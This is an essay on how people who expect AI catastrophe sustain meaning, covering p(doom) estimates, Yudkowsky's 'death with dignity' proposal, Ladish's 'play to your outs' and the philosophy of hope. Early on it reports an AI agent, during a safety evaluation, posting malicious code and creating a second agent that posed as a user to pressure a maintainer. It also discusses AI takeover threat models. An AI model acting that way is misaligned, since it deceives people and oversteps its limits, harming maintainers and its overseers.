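# Sustaining meaning while believing catastrophe from advanced AI is likely

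## The belief that AI catastrophe is likely, and how it threatens meaning

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many who study its dangers, think it may kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. A few expect this within years. The belief is awkward to live with because those who hold it have jobs, pensions, children and unfinished projects, most of which depend on a future they think may not come. For several years they have argued in public about how to go on. Their answers, which often contradict each other, draw on older thought about death and nuclear war.

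*AI catastrophe* means that advanced AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. A person's *p(doom)* is their estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe.

### Who expects catastrophe, and at what odds

The usual argument starts from the idea that an AI can be clever without sharing human goals. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, two pioneers of the technology, made this argument to an audience in Toronto. Companies train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers. This training strengthens whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the makers intended. Christiano's example was an AI agent built on Claude, Anthropic's model. During a safety evaluation, the agent posted malicious code on a public software site, then created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and pressed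 the human maintainer to accept the code. People can still find out what an agent of that ability has done. The larger fear is superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost everything, and especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. If superintelligence arrives before researchers have solved *alignment*, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend, people would have no obvious way to take control back.

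This reasoning is old, but most of the public first encountered it in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He granted that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes, but complained that they kept building because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's product (he did keep a stake in OpenAI). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani,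 2026).

The reply from inside the company drew more attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Many retellings left out a qualification that appears in the fuller text in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, and worried about what self-improvement would produce. Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10% in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research. Nanda called that number "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite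 safety risk*.

Christiano's warning carried weight because he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) noted when he changed his tone in September. In November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he called his most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would have as much success as a private citizen fighting the US military. Christiano thought many people were reasonably likely to die in a takeover and that, even if they survived, human self-determination would be over. He would not say exactly what he meant by "high", but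 he described the risk as "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would reduce it by slowing development. A few days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk for the coming year closer to 10% than to 1%.

Other published figures range from almost zero to near-certainty. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hinton at 10% to 20% for extinction and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25% for things going "really, really badly". A table in Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*, puts Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, above 80% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), above 95%. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, Christiano's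 is for takeover within three, and several others have no date.

The difference between a 10% and a 95% chance of catastrophe is easy to underrate, because both sound terrible. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 95% is 19 to 1, a factor of 171 apart. Suppose a student is about to begin seven years of medical training. If the risk is 10% over a decade, spread evenly across the years, it comes to about 1% a year, and the student has a 93% chance of finishing before any catastrophe. A 50% risk over three years comes to about 21% a year, and if that rate persists, the student's chance of finishing first drops to one in five. Someone who puts the risk at 10% ought to fear the catastrophe and perhaps work against it, but should also plan to grow old. Someone who puts it at 95% has little reason to expect to grow old, so advice that suits one of them can understate or exaggerate the danger for the other.

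People can reasonably question how much these numbers should govern their lives. Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign, because there are no past extinctions from which to calculate a rate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hinton conceding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He also reports a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 below 5%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate and that plenty of serious researchers give far lower ones, some of them effectively zero. Axios suggests that "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. This is a reason not to be too sure of one's own estimate, but a weaker reason for calm, because a number with no data behind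 it could be too low as easily as too high. The belief unsettles the person who holds it whether or not it is right.

### What there is to lose

Psychologists usually divide meaning in life into three parts. *Purpose* is having aims that direct what one does. *Coherence* is the sense that one's life and the world are intelligible. *Significance* is the sense that one's life matters. A person can have one of these without the others. Someone who works on safety at a company building the dangerous technology may have a strong sense of purpose and still struggle for coherence, because the same work contributes to both the danger and the defence against it.

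"Meaning" can also refer to either a feeling or a fact. Psychologists mostly study the feeling, by asking people how far they agree that their lives have a purpose or make sense. Philosophers more often ask whether a life is meaningful, regardless of how the person living it feels. A man can feel deeply fulfilled working for a swindler, and a scientist can die wrongly convinced that her work was worthless. The distinction matters for people who expect catastrophe. A distraction might restore their feeling of meaning without settling whether anything they do is worth doing, and a sound argument that their lives remain meaningful might not console them.

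### Three threats

The belief threatens meaning in at least three ways, which need separate treatment because a reply to one may not answer the others.

**Believing that catastrophe is likely can undermine projects that depend on the future.** Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, still has the retirement account he opened as an engineer at Google, but he has paid nothing into it for about ten years. He told a podcast that he saw a better than even chance "that we don't have a decade at this point", as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Retirement savings are the clearest case, because they are useful only later. Many other projects depend partly on the future, such as planting forests, beginning research that one's students will have to finish, and saving family papers for grandchildren. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued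 that far more of what we value depends on later generations than we notice. Dinner with friends seems to depend on them much less. The threat is mainly to purpose, though people need not lose all of it. Soares kept working after he stopped saving, and said that he does everything he can to prevent the catastrophe, which he does not think is inevitable.

**One's own efforts seem too small to matter.** Rosie Campbell, who did policy research at OpenAI until 2024, told the makers of the Palisade videos that before she left, the organisation was splitting into silos and it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction. Even someone without a high p(doom) could face this difficulty, because they could think humanity's prospects are quite good and still conclude that nothing they do will change them. Competition between companies adds to the worry, because a researcher who stops may be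 handing the work to someone less worried. In his thread, Coxon urged colleagues not to let the thought that "it's happening anyway" make them put their heads down. His own resignation counts a little against that thought, because it had more effect than Soares, an experienced campaigner, expected. A day or two beforehand, Soares had advised him to consider organising his coworkers instead of quitting, and afterwards said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him. Most resignations don't have more effect than expected, and nobody can tell in advance which will.

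**Oneself and one's family may die early.** Christiano told an audience in Toronto that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was "an AI accident". The Canadian journalist Paul Wells, who had been reading about the risks only distractedly, began his report on the lectures by saying that he could hardly believe he was writing it. The lectures had made the danger feel "more real and urgent". Early death is the most familiar of these threats, and people with grave illnesses face it every day. But a dying parent can usually hope that their children will live and that someone will remember them. In the worst form of AI catastrophe nobody survives, so much of that comfort is lost.

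### Four kinds of distress

Calm is poor evidence that someone doesn't really believe AI catastrophe is likely, because people react very differently to the same threat, and much of what they feel is not fear. Still, outsiders sometimes find believers' calm harder to accept than the belief itself. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes a long, careful post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw "maybe 20%" odds that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg responds that anyone who truly believed this would be out of their mind with fear. He finds it easier to understand the activists who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

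Anxiety is apprehension about a possible harm. Uncertainty feeds it, and it repeatedly draws attention back to the threat, which can move a person to act or wear them out. Despair means giving up on an outcome one still cares about because effort seems pointless. It differs from indifference, which involves no such caring, and from pessimism. Soares thinks catastrophe is more likely than not but does not behave like someone in despair, while a person with a p(doom) of 10% might be in deep despair. Grief is the response to a loss. It can begin before the loss occurs, as it can for families of the dying, and a person may grieve for the future they had expected their children to have while working full days to save it.

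Burnout has less to do with the prospect of catastrophe than any of these. It consists of exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness after prolonged stress at work, and a nurse who has never thought about AI risk can have it. Rest or another job may relieve burnout without changing the belief that catastrophe is likely. But people with burnout can mistake it for insight. A tired researcher who can no longer see the point of an experiment may blame humanity's poor prospects when the cause is eighteen months without a holiday. People can also mistake grief for burnout, and telling a grieving person to take a fortnight off doesn't help much.

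### Four answers

People who expect catastrophe, and some of their critics, have proposed four main answers. Yudkowsky proposes to *die with dignity*, which means treating survival as very unlikely and finding worth in whatever improves its odds, which he measures on a logarithmic scale. Others focus on the remaining chance of survival and choose work that could still succeed. Some accept the prospect of catastrophe and get on with ordinary life, including having children and playing tennis. Others hold that the dread itself is the problem, either because the probability estimates are too uncertain to justify it or because it hurts people without making anyone safer.

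The tennis comes from C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the atomic bomb, which imagined the bomb falling on people playing games instead of cowering. Soares recalled the passage on the podcast and amended it to "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties." People who would carry on with ordinary life and people who would lobby disagree about what the belief obliges a person to do. The answer depends partly on the odds, since lobbying looks better when the outcome is open, and partly on whether an effort is worth making even if it fails. Ordinary life also raises the question of whether its pleasures and duties keep their value if humanity ends soon afterwards. The disagreement over dread depends at least partly on evidence about whether people who confront a danger every day cope better or worse than people who avoid thinking about it.

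## Dying with dignity: Yudkowsky's proposal

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky told readers of LessWrong, the internet forum he founded, that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even put up much of a fight. Since survival looked unattainable, he suggested helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post drew more than 500 comments. Many readers could not tell how much he was joking, and many took "dignity" to mean resignation, although he gave the word a mathematical definition that rules out resignation.

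Yudkowsky wrote the proposal at a low point for his institute, MIRI. He and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. By about 2003 he had concluded that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment. It began its last large research push in 2017. Soares reported in December 2020 that the push had largely failed, and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

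### Why aim at dignity

Yudkowsky was pessimistic about institutions as well as technology. He imagined that Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, might one day enable someone at DeepMind to warn, speculatively, that a system was planning to deceive its makers. The managers would ask what they could do about it, and nobody would know. Unsure whether the warning was right, and with rival projects close behind, the managers would carry on.

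If humanity's chance of survival is so small that it rounds to zero, it will still round to zero after a heroic effort doubles it. People who judge their work by whether humanity survives will then see no difference between a good year and a wasted one, and many of them will stop working.

Yudkowsky proposed changing what counts as success. In his view, if an AI project's managers hear a warning and reject it for reasonable-sounding reasons, humanity dies with a little more dignity than if nobody had warned them. A serious attempt at alignment also adds dignity, even if it fails. He was sad that the Earth would probably be lost but not that MIRI had tried, because otherwise people would have died wondering whether the problem had been easy.

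*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary by a LessWrong reader, presents Yudkowsky's proposal as one of three options for people who care about survival but see no decent chance of it. They can change their psychology so that bad odds no longer drain their motivation, which would be ideal but rarely works. They can change their beliefs and decide that there is hope. Or they can change their goal from survival, which is all or nothing, to dignity, which they can earn a little at a time, starting this week. Changing beliefs or goals is risky because it may lead people to choose differently than they would if they simply wanted humanity to live. On this reading, Yudkowsky prefers to change the goal because a false belief does more damage. Beliefs support one another, so a comforting mistake about one's own project soon distorts one's predictions about AI in general. Soldiers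 in a hopeless battle do something similar when they resolve to fight to the last breath instead of telling themselves that a miracle will save them.

Yudkowsky thought survival was still slightly possible. He expected everyone to be wrong about many things in a technology that nobody has built before, and one of those errors might make the problem easier. Humanity could use such luck only if some people were already doing serious work when it arrived, so with enough dignity it might not die at all. But he told readers not to count on this. When engineers misunderstand rocketry, he argued, their rocket usually explodes sooner than they feared instead of flying perfectly on half the fuel.

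### How much of it was a joke

The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" The relieved reader then asks which world to live in, and Yudkowsky advises finding out what is true.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, later wrote a clarification that both Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. By his account, only two parts of the post were jokes. One was the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Bensinger explained that neither is a strategy, since a high p(doom) is a belief and dignity is a way of thinking about one's work. The other was the answer about April Fools' Day, in which Yudkowsky half-pretends that everything before it was a joke. Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky meant the rest, apart from loose expressions such as a "0%" chance.

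Bensinger also clarified that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity or hold any particular p(doom). Much of its research leadership did think success was very unlikely. But when Bensinger had surveyed the staff a year earlier, the five who replied put the chance of AI ruining the future at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of them saw roughly a one-in-three chance of success.

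Yudkowsky used the joke to give frightened readers an easy way to retreat from the subject. The joke also left some people in the field unsure whether MIRI still had any plan, even though he recommends speaking plainly in the same post.

### What one bit is worth

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's *log odds* of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each added bit doubles the odds. A 50% chance has odds of 1 and log odds of zero, and anything worse than even has negative log odds. Three quite different improvements are each worth about one bit:

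| Chance of survival | Odds before | Odds after | Probability added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 499 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 25% to 40% | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 15 percentage points |
| 90% to 94.7% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 4.7 percentage points |

Raising humanity's chance of survival from 25% to 40% counts the same on Yudkowsky's scale as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%, but it adds 150 times as much probability. With eight billion people alive, the first increase saves 1.2 billion lives on average, compared with eight million for the second.

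Counting in bits is less perverse than it looks, because bits measure what each contributor added rather well. If ten groups each double the odds, adding one bit apiece, together they raise a 0.1% chance to slightly better than even. The first group adds a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds nearly 17 points, but the tenth could not have done so without the other nine, so it seems unfair to give it almost all the credit.

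Log odds work less well as a guide to choosing between projects with uncertain effects. When the effects are known, log odds and probability rank projects the same way, because one rises whenever the other does. But if the chance of survival is 1%, the two measures can disagree about a project that is sure to raise it to 2% (A) and one that has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise achieves nothing (B). A adds about 1 bit. B adds 6.6 bits one time in ten, an average of 0.66, so someone maximizing the average number of bits would choose A. Yet humanity's overall chance of survival is 2% with A and 5.9% with B, so choosing A gives up about two-thirds of the chance B offers in exchange for a steadier score. One can avoid this mistake by calculating the overall chance first and then taking its log odds, which is probably what Yudkowsky had in mind, but the overall chance is then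 enough to make the choice without the logarithm.

How hard to work also depends on the probability of survival. Plotted against its log odds, the chance of survival forms an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a 50% chance and about 0.001 at a 0.1% chance, so the same small gain in log odds raises the chance of survival about 250 times as much at 50%. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed to be around 50%, because effort mattered more there. He said he had borrowed against his future to do so and "burned myself out to some degree", a deliberate choice that he did not regret. Now that the curve looked flat, he was taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard, and felt he could be kind to himself about it.

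Someone who valued bits of dignity for their own sake would have no reason to reduce their effort as long as it still produced bits at the same rate. Yudkowsky did reduce his effort, so it seems fair to treat dignity as a source of motivation and to base decisions about projects and working hours on ordinary probability.

It also follows that few people need this change of goal. At Christiano's even odds, one bit adds the most to the chance of survival, and wanting to raise that chance is motive enough. Even at a p(doom) of 95%, one bit raises the chance of survival from 5% to about 9.5%, which is a great many lives in expectation. The change of goal mainly helps people who think survival is so unlikely that doubling the chance still feels like nothing.

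### How to behave when the cause looks lost

Yudkowsky uses "dying with dignity" to mean continuing to fight for survival, nearly the opposite of its usual sense, in which a patient stops treatment. When his imaginary reader asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless battle, he replies, "Don't be ridiculous", because acceptance would not improve the odds. In his view, people may regret the loss of their planet as much as they like, and they die with a little more dignity if they fight a little longer without deceiving themselves about the likely result.

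That proviso leads to the most useful argument in the post, which holds at almost any p(doom). Suppose an engineer has a clever scheme for aligning AI that nearly everyone expects to fail. If it fails, everybody dies anyway, so all the value seems to lie in the worlds where it works, and she may as well assume that it will.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to assume that an unpleasant fact is false just because its truth would mean doom. People who do this rarely stop at one assumption. When they meet another such fact, they assume that it is false too. Five independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being right, are all right about once in 3,000 times, so anyone who relies on all five is almost certainly preparing for the wrong world. Schemes in an untested field also tend to work much less often than expected. Desperate schemes often do harm, because they use up money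 and people and because their inventors can dismiss any objection by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because some people kept working on the problem as it was and were ready when an unexpected opening came.

Most of these are claims about how people behave, and he supports them with experience rather than data. He overstates one of them when he says that if something in an untested domain seems to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is 0%. That would rule out most first attempts. But his central point doesn't depend on this rule. A researcher can reasonably choose a project with a 5% chance of success when the alternatives have 1%, as long as she continues to believe the chance is 5% and notices when the project starts to fail. The safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who proposed the rival framing of playing for whatever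 chances of winning remain, needs the same distinction between pursuing an unlikely project and believing it will succeed.

Yudkowsky thinks panicking in public, such as running through the streets wailing, is undignified. He says anyone who needs a breakdown should have it in their bedroom or with a trusted friend. He argues that if the public comes to associate the belief that catastrophe is likely with people who can't control themselves, those who hold it will be in a worse position when a real chance appears.

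He also rejects telling everyone that things are fine so that they die happy. If good people lie whenever they think it helps, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate, even with each other. A group that had misled the public for years would struggle to make anyone listen when something could be done. Yudkowsky had tried for some time to avoid alarming people, and it hadn't worked. He now thought humanity's chances were slightly better if people discussed the danger openly, even though a few listeners might react badly.

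Some of those listeners might do something drastic. If everyone is about to die, theft or sabotage can seem justified by a chance of rescue. Yudkowsky compares this to robbing a bank and giving the money to the poor. Some people immediately think of the insurance costs, the likelihood of getting caught and what would happen to society if everyone with a good cause did the same. He advises people who don't think of such things unprompted to stop calculating consequences and ask whether the act is plainly wrong. He writes that his own ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure", because breaking one's principles wouldn't save the world anyway and one would lose both.

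This last reason gets weaker as the odds improve. At a 0.1% chance of survival, a crime would achieve almost nothing, but someone who puts the chance at 50% could persuade themselves that a crime might decide the outcome. The likelihood that such schemes backfire should restrain that person, together with whatever objection they have to crime in itself. Yudkowsky called himself only "relatively safe" to be near while the world was ending and declined to promise it. He admitted that he had failed to teach the same restraint to some of his self-proclaimed fans.

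### Staying sane

Someone can agree with all of this and still lie awake. Yudkowsky's *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025) describes three methods that he uses himself. He wrote it at the request of Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, and warned that hardly anyone would be able to copy the methods.

Yudkowsky begins by rejecting the role of someone who goes mad as the world ends. He considers it a cliché, and as an author he does not want to write himself as one, a habit he traces to about the age of nine. Journalists who ask how he copes often seem to want a tortured soul to show their readers, and he would rather not present himself that way.

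Yudkowsky also tries not to make the catastrophe about himself. As a teenager he tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI, which he now considers a mistake. He worked out what had gone wrong and changed his habits of thought, but did not make repentance his identity. He sympathises with President Truman, who lost his temper when Robert Oppenheimer came to him full of remorse over the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky thinks the remorse turned the bomb into a story about Oppenheimer.

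Lastly, he decides to stay sane. He compares this to a trick for getting out of bed, in which he pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture prompt him to move. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. Similarly, he refuses to rehearse the idea that a breakdown would be the natural response to bad news, since he thinks people often break down partly because they expect to. He insists that this is not self-deception, as he must to be consistent with what he wrote in 2022. The distinction seems sound, because a plan to stay calm involves no belief about whether AI will kill anyone and so can't make one's estimate of the danger less accurate.

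The evidence that Yudkowsky's approach works is his account of his own mind and a few replies. Arnold said that he had caught himself drifting into melodrama and that various versions of "have you considered just not doing that?" had helped. Others had a different problem, such as one reader who was anxious about everyone dying and said that drama had little to do with it. This reader had once slept badly until their girlfriend pointed out that they were reading *The Precipice*, a book about human extinction, before bed. They slept better after they stopped reading it. Yudkowsky excludes some cases, and says that medication will probably help a person whose brain is short of a neurotransmitter more than clear thinking will.

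Kaj Sotala, another commenter, raised the harder problem that a person can avoid every foolish or theatrical act and still have no idea what to do. If their sense of meaning rested on the world outlasting them and on leaving some mark on it, they have lost what guided them. Someone offered "Stay still, die quietly" as a base plan, which anybody was free to replace with a better one. That plan is better than going mad, but most people would want more from their remaining years. Other commenters suggested devoting part of one's effort to saving the world, or contributing to something larger than oneself that exists now, whether or not it lasts. The second suggestion works well for a nurse, whose patients get better this week, but is harder to apply to someone compiling a dictionary that will take forty years.

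Dignity gives Sotala's person something to do only if they can affect the odds. A safety researcher or a senator's aide might gain a small fraction of a bit, but a cellist with no talent for politics will gain almost none, and Yudkowsky's scale gives her no reason to practise. He never said that dignity was the only thing worth having, but he didn't say what else was. His proposal mainly helps people who fear that their efforts are too small to matter. It does much less for people whose projects needed a future, or who are afraid for their children.

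### Whether it breeds surrender

Many readers thought "dignity" was a euphemism for surrender. One of the first to reply rejected the phrase whatever the odds, because aiming for dignity felt like giving up and he would never fight as hard for it as for a future he wanted. Another thought Yudkowsky should have written "heroism" throughout, because it was just as accurate and more motivating. A third took the premise literally and proposed hospice care for civilisation, which would become the main task once nobody could delay the end any further. Some readers reported distress, though at least one said the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment, since the experts clearly had no solution. Bensinger thought dignity kept people from losing touch with reality and defiance kept them from losing motivation, so he advised trying both and keeping whichever worked.

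The framing does not seem to have led to surrender at MIRI, an obvious place to look for it. MIRI had scaled back by 2022, when it spent $5.4 million, its lowest yearly total from 2019 to 2024, according to a later appeal for donations (MIRI, 2025). But in early 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. In 2023 MIRI also began to prioritize policy and public communication over research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, thought that such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. He pursued them while acknowledging the poor odds, much as Yudkowsky had recommended.

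In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI's researchers also began drafting the agreement that governments would need, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out one version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), by June 2026 the institute had published a newspaper article calling for the US to lead a global halt, had six governance papers accepted at a workshop and was running a daily news service. On the book's first anniversary, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away a thousand electronic copies to celebrate "still being alive and fighting".

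So MIRI did not surrender, but that is weak evidence that dignity keeps people going, since MIRI changed course partly because its hopes had risen. After the release of ChatGPT, officials and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's 2022 prediction that nobody would listen in the end was at least too gloomy. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in the US and the UK that would ban the technology. These are only bills, and Yudkowsky had also warned that if one or two companies backed off, another would destroy the world about a year later, a problem that only a much wider agreement could solve. Still, public attention was the kind of lucky surprise he had told people to be ready for, and MIRI could use it because it still had staff who could make the case.

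An institute's staff have salaries and colleagues, so their experience is also a poor guide to how a reader copes alone with the same idea. Readers who quietly gave up after reading the post in 2022 would have left no comparable public record.

MIRI's public message has become more hopeful than the post was, although its view of the danger has hardly softened. MIRI concedes on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and still calls extinction the default outcome. Yet Bensinger and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in their book that the situation is "not hopeless".

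## Working for the remaining chance of survival

Jeffrey Ladish shared the aim of Yudkowsky's proposal but found its name depressing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022), posted within days of the proposal, he granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of its survival. He doubted that talk of dying would help him work toward that goal. The name made him picture a terminally ill patient who was calm and no longer fighting. Imagining how good the future could be if humanity won helped him get up in the morning.

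If humanity survives, it will probably be because somebody found a plan that worked, and people who expect every plan to fail are less likely to look for one. Ladish thought the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than people coming up with dangerous ones. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation. Even when survival is unlikely, an improvement too small to measure is worth working for. With eight billion people alive, raising a 5% chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point saves 80,000 lives on average.

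### Playing to one's outs

Ladish got the idea from Eli Rose, who pointed out in conversation that players of *Magic: The Gathering* have a strategy for games they are likely to lose. In this card game, two players attack each other with creatures and spells until one runs out of life points. Suppose a player will lose within a turn or two, and her opponent has five points left. Her only creature can either attack for two points or block. Blocking would delay her defeat but cost her the creature, and no card left in her deck could then win the game. Attacking would leave her opponent with three points, and one of the 20 cards left in her deck is a spell that deals three. That card is her *out*. She attacks because it gives her a 5% chance of drawing that card next and winning, even though she will probably lose.

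Nobody knows which outs humanity has left, so Ladish thought that playing to them might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. This could involve searching for workable alignment methods, finding exceptionally talented researchers, or devising policies that gain time and slow the race between developers. He admitted that he knew of no outs himself, and he worked on things he thought an out would require.

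Someone choosing a job could reason in the same way. Imagine a researcher who thinks humanity will survive only if governments slow development, somebody finds a working alignment method, and the companies then use it. She gives the first a 40% chance, the second a 25% chance if the first happens, and the third a 50% chance if both do. Multiplying these gives humanity a 5% chance of survival. If her work could raise the chance of finding a method from 25% to 35%, humanity's chance would rise to 7%. She can do that work without believing that governments will act or that companies will behave well, as long as both are possible and other people are working on them.

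Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. That is nearly right, but the strategies can differ because a card player wants the best overall chance of winning, and the choice that gives it does not always give the highest average number of bits.

### Whether this differs from wishful planning

Playing to outs can look like the comforting assumptions Yudkowsky warned against, since the player plans around a card she will probably not draw. Ladish responded by distinguishing "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must go right for humanity to survive at all.

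The researcher in the example works on alignment because she thinks every future in which humanity survives contains a working method. If no such method exists, her effort is wasted, but she has not harmed any other way of surviving. But someone who assumes that her own favourite method will succeed neglects or damages humanity's chances of surviving through another method or by not building superintelligence. She may tell politicians that a treaty is unnecessary, or help a company build a stronger model because she expects to be able to control it. She will also misjudge the odds, because treating a 25% chance as a certainty raises her estimate of humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 20%.

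People can only play to their outs if they know which things must go right, and unlike a card player who has read her own deck, they mostly don't. Joe Collman, a commenter on Ladish's post, thought the analogy needed a prominent warning that nobody will ever know all their outs. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. Failing to ask whether anyone else has a better idea has the same effect as consciously assuming that nobody does. It is also convenient, and therefore tempting, to believe that humanity cannot survive without one's own specialty.

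Other commenters concluded that people should prefer generally sound work to any particular out. One compared the situation to that of a programmer who tidies the code because they don't know where the bugs are. Another expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes. These are good reasons to choose work that would still help if one's theory of how humanity survives turned out to be wrong. Training capable researchers passes that test, and gaining time usually does too. With that restriction, Ladish's distinction holds up fairly well, although it then leads to much the same work as Yudkowsky recommended.

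The analogy also obscures how much the size of the out matters. In *Magic*, any win is better than any defeat, so a player should take her best chance however small it is. One commenter observed that a drastic act may be worth a great deal of pain if it raises humanity's chance by two percentage points, but may not be if it raises it by a hundredth of that. Large stakes make this worse, because almost any sacrifice looks small beside 80,000 lives, including sacrifices that other people would have to make. Ladish replied that most violent or crazy plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that the people drawn to them tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. This is not very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people. Doing huge damage is also much easier than solving alignment, so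 a few readers who drew the wrong lesson could do more harm than many who drew the right one could do good. Ladish accepted that this was a legitimate concern.

He was very confident that the dignity framing was bad for him, somewhat confident that outs would help people like him, and not very confident about everyone else. One commenter suggested using both framings at different times. The commenter had needed a period of mourning, which they dated to October 2017, but did not think mourning was the right mood for a working day.

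### Whether hope is reasonable at 5%

Ladish wrote that "hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive". Most philosophers who have written on hope would agree, although they disagree about what hope is.

On the standard view, to hope for something is to want it and to believe that it is possible but not certain. Nearly all versions set no minimum probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017). A researcher who wants humanity to survive and puts the chance at 5% therefore counts as hoping. So does a colleague who wants it just as much and gives the same estimate, but has despaired. The standard view cannot explain how these two people differ, so several philosophers have added a third condition.

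*Hope and Its Place in Mind* (Pettit, 2004) argues that hope in its stronger form includes a decision about how to act. Philip Pettit starts with advice for people renovating a house. If the builder quotes $100,000, they should plan as if the work will cost $110,000. They can still believe the quote, but planning for the higher figure protects them from an overrun and saves them from revising their plans whenever the price of timber changes. Hope involves a similar decision, but in the optimistic direction. A person who fears losing heart acts as if the outcome she wants has a good chance, whatever she believes about the odds. Pettit calls this "cognitive resolve". He points out that many people find a 10% chance so discouraging that they try less hard and end up with a smaller one. By resolving to hope, they can give success "the 10 percent chance it really has".

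Acting as if the chance of survival were good would help a researcher with a p(doom) of 95% to keep working, because she could stop asking herself whether to continue every time a company releases a stronger model. But it could mislead her about what to work on. A losing card player who acted as if she had a good chance of winning would hold her creature back to block, since that is often sensible when a game is going well. She finds the play that could still win only by reasoning from the real odds. Pettit also allows hopeful people to refuse to listen to discouraging evidence. That can be reasonable for a patient, but it usually isn't for a safety researcher, because noticing that a method has failed is part of the job.

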